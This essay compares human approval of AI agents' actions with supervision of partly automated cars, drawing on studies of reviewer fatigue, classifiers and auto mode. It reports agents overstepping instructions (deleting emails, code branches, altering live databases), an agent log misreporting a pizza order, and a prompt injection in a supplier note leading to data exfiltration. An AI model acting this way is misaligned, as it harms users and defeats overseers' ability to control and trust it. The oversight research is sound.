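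*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, suggests why people come to check agents less closely. How closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, time, and fatigue. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, however, researchers have to insert some deliberately.

### One dangerous command in a session

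Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers in a test environment. They knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent once testers had already seen 50 or more prompts.

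Anthropic also ran the same commands through its classifier, a separate AI model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the commands it let through.

Those two numbers give a rough estimate of how many more dangerous commands a person would catch after the classifier. People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, or about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

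Real users probably do better than 13.6 percent. The testers had no code of their own to lose, much as drivers in a simulator are in no danger. The fall from 17 to 5 percent could also be partly due to selection, since the testers who answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. And Anthropic was testing a product that it wanted to make the default. But to match the classifier, real users would have to do more than six times as well as the testers.

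The classifier's 89 percent may also be too high, because "clearly dangerous" commands are the easy cases. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude Code went further than an employee wanted. It missed 17 percent, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

### What reviewers miss when they do look

The testers may not have read the prompts. People in other experiments had more reason to be suspicious and still missed a lot.

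In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach. Some of their approvals were hardly mistakes, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight. With that action excluded, they blocked 68 percent of the overreach.

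A second group received only 10 requests because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. This group blocked 53.9 percent, so fewer interruptions did not make people noticeably more careful, at least in such a short session. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent. Its members mostly told the assistant to ask each time, and when it asked about overreach, they approved two-thirds of the requests.

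The information in the request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened several steps earlier. The researchers had 80 people judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

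| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

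Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

Programmers who could inspect and run an agent's code also missed faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 participants used an agent whose code sometimes contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. They fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39 percent. In four-fifths of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

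The catch rates in these experiments broadly fall as errors become rarer. People shown the short description refused 45 percent of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe, and 14 percent when a session contained only one. The participants and tasks differed too much between experiments to prove that rarity was the cause. But research on watching for rare signals predicts this pattern, and dangerous requests are probably rarer in everyday use than in any of these studies.

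### Where the comparison with driving holds

Drivers who borrowed a Volvo for a month grew less attentive as they got used to it, and Claude Code users similarly grant more blanket approvals as they get used to the tool. People also supervise agents less on complex tasks, where approving every step is less practical because there can be hundreds of them. Anthropic estimates that when other companies used its models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones.

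People's alarm after a visible failure also wears off quickly. Programmers in Dissanayake's experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Similarly, on the Volvo test track, an earlier error did little to prepare drivers for the obstacle.

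People who delegate the work also lose track of it, as Bainbridge argued about control rooms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies that argument to agents and claims that overseeing them erodes the skills that oversight needs. The long-term evidence for this is thin, but the short-term problem is easy to observe. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. A driver can at least look at the road, whereas this participant relied on the agent's account of what it had done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns about systems that act and then write the reports that justify their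 actions.

Blame also falls on the reviewer in both fields. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers tell users to check the agent's work but give them few ways to do it. Tesla has defended itself in a similar way. NHTSA's reply about foreseeable misuse applies to agents too, because a developer whose own data show that users approve almost everything can foresee that some will approve a disastrous action.

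### Where it breaks down

Unlike a moving car, an agent that needs approval does nothing until someone answers, so research on takeover times is irrelevant to approval gates. But people use little of the time they have. Yan's participants, approving every action, spent about eight seconds on each. Time alone isn't enough, either. In Hossain's study, reviewers who were told the consequence decided faster than those who read the log, and did no worse. Waiting is also a large part of why people switch the gate off, because an agent that stops every minute can't finish a long job overnight.

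Approval may require knowledge the reviewer doesn't have. Almost any licensed driver can recognise a stopped lorry, but someone who asks an agent to build a website may not know what a shell command will delete. In Dissanayake's experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Training people to use an agent therefore doesn't replace knowledge of the subject. Monitoring reviewers' attention, as cameras do with drivers, wouldn't supply that knowledge either.

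People who review an agent's actions may also face attackers, who can plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Level 2 drivers don't have this problem, because nobody designs roads to fool them. The Singapore Consensus notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks intended to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Some differences favour agents. Many of their mistakes can be undone, for example by restoring yesterday's copy of a file, which has no equivalent in driving. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though it relied on one of its own models to make that judgement.

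Agents have no natural equivalent of miles, however, so it is hard to say how often they go wrong. Suppose two agents each do one harmful thing in 1,000 tasks. If the first takes 20 actions per task and the second takes 100, the second looks five times as safe per action although it is no safer to use. Harm is also harder to count than crashes, which are obvious. Participants in Dissanayake's study handed over 43 faulty programs, believing most of them were correct. There is also no established benchmark for how often a person doing the same office work would delete the wrong file.

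Many copies of the same agent can also make the same error. This happens with robotaxis too, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed, but software can spread much further than 3,000 cars. If 1,000 users receive the same dangerous request and refuse it at the rate of Anthropic's testers, about 860 of them approve it. Even such a poor human backup can be useful if someone collects reports from the other 140, because the developer can then fix the fault for everyone.

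### Remove the reviewer

People draw three conclusions from this evidence. The first, Anthropic's, is that an automatic check should replace a person who approves by habit. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which the classifier, rather than the user, reviews risky actions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) makes a related case, using a survey of 205 users about sharing data with agents to design a model that predicts what a user would permit. Such a model could save effort, but Yan's results show that people often permit things they never asked for, so copying their choices is risky.

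Auto mode replaces the person with another backup, a classifier, so it differs from taking the safety driver out of a Waymo. It is closer to automatic emergency braking, which doesn't tire. The classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. It also reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

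Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence than its experiment. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users choose the mode, just as Tesla owners choose when to turn on FSD, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm across all sessions.

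A test of planted instructions is even weaker evidence about the classifier. In auto mode, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with every check switched off. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but worries most about such attacks and points out that the classifier let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

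Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. The case for removing the reviewer is therefore strongest where the reviewer was approving requests without really checking them.

### Make the supervision work

Mitchell and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They want developers to add deliberate pauses to agents and design displays that help people regain their grasp of the task. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep them in practice. The EU's AI Act, which they cite, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so removing the person may not be an option in some settings.

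The driving record is only somewhat encouraging. Reminders kept Volvo drivers' eyes on the road, yet 28 percent still hit the obstacle. Similarly, a display redesigned by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With Hossain's best display, almost a quarter of unsafe requests still got through.

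Asking people fewer and better questions looks more promising than asking them to concentrate. Users reject 39 percent of plans, so reviewing a plan before work starts seems to engage them. But the agent may not follow the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers often assume it will. Planting occasional test errors might also keep reviewers alert, but if Dissanayake's result is right, the effect could disappear by the next task.

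### Restrict the agent until it needs no reviewer

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) draws directly on driving. It calls Level 2 the worst configuration because the automation encourages trust but leaves the person responsible for failures. It credits driverless service to strict limits, testing and a safe fallback, as well as better driving software, and recommends similar limits, testing and fallbacks for AI that rewrites computer systems.

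Its claim about Level 2 goes beyond the evidence. Drivers lose attention, but nobody has shown that supervised cars crash more than ordinary ones. The paper also argues for an automatic fallback partly because handing control back to a person under time pressure works badly, but an agent that waits for approval puts no such pressure on the person. The poor catch rates in the experiments above are a better reason to limit what an agent can do.

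Other work also supports limiting what agents can do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many bad actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. If that holds generally, preventing a bad action is more effective than relying on someone to catch it. But a restricted agent is less useful. Anthropic describes running its agent in a sealed-off environment as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability. BMW blamed weak demand when it dropped its tightly restricted Level 3 system, and developers of restricted agents could face weak demand too.

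### What robotaxis had first

Waymo removed its safety drivers only after it had put several other protections in place. Agents have some of them.

| Before or alongside driverless service | Waymo | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Chosen streets in chosen cities | Available, but users can often widen it themselves |
| Safe stop | The car pulls over or stops in its lane | Easy to halt, but halting doesn't undo earlier actions |
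| Long supervised testing | Millions of miles with trained safety drivers | Very heavy use, mostly by ordinary users who catch few errors |
| Published mileage | Running totals that outsiders can compare with federal crash files | Percentages and samples from some developers |

A bounded domain protects people only if software outside the agent enforces it. Yan describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Anthropic's incident log includes agents that deleted shared branches of code and attempted changes to a live database. An instruction in plain language is a request that an agent can fail to follow. A Waymo, by contrast, can't take a passenger to a city it doesn't serve, however the passenger words the request. Claude Code can run inside an enforced boundary, but many users write broad approval rules that remove much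 of the boundary's effect.

Stopping is usually easier for an agent than for a car, which can block an ambulance when it stops. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session. But stopping halfway through reorganising files can leave them in a worse state than before. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that agents prefer reversible steps, such as writing a draft instead of sending a message, or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of erasing it. An agent that took only reversible steps could stop at any point with little risk of lasting damage.

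The evidence on AI agents falls furthest short of the driving record in supervised testing. Waymo used trained safety drivers, and its researchers simulated what would have happened without them. Ordinary users are a poor substitute for those drivers. If users refuse only a small share of dangerous requests, months of use without complaints don't show that the agent made no errors. The closest equivalent to Waymo's simulations is a set of 52 real cases that Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later. These are far too few to show how often the agent would do harm without supervision.

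The three conclusions depend on these protections to different degrees. Restricting agents means building the first two. Better supervision would make the third more useful, because alert reviewers would find the errors that developers need to fix. Removing the reviewer relies on all four, and it is the step developers are already taking. Anthropic has published more than enough to show that its classifier outperforms inattentive testers, but it has not published a running total of sessions and harmful actions that an outsider could check, as IIHS checked Waymo's crashes.
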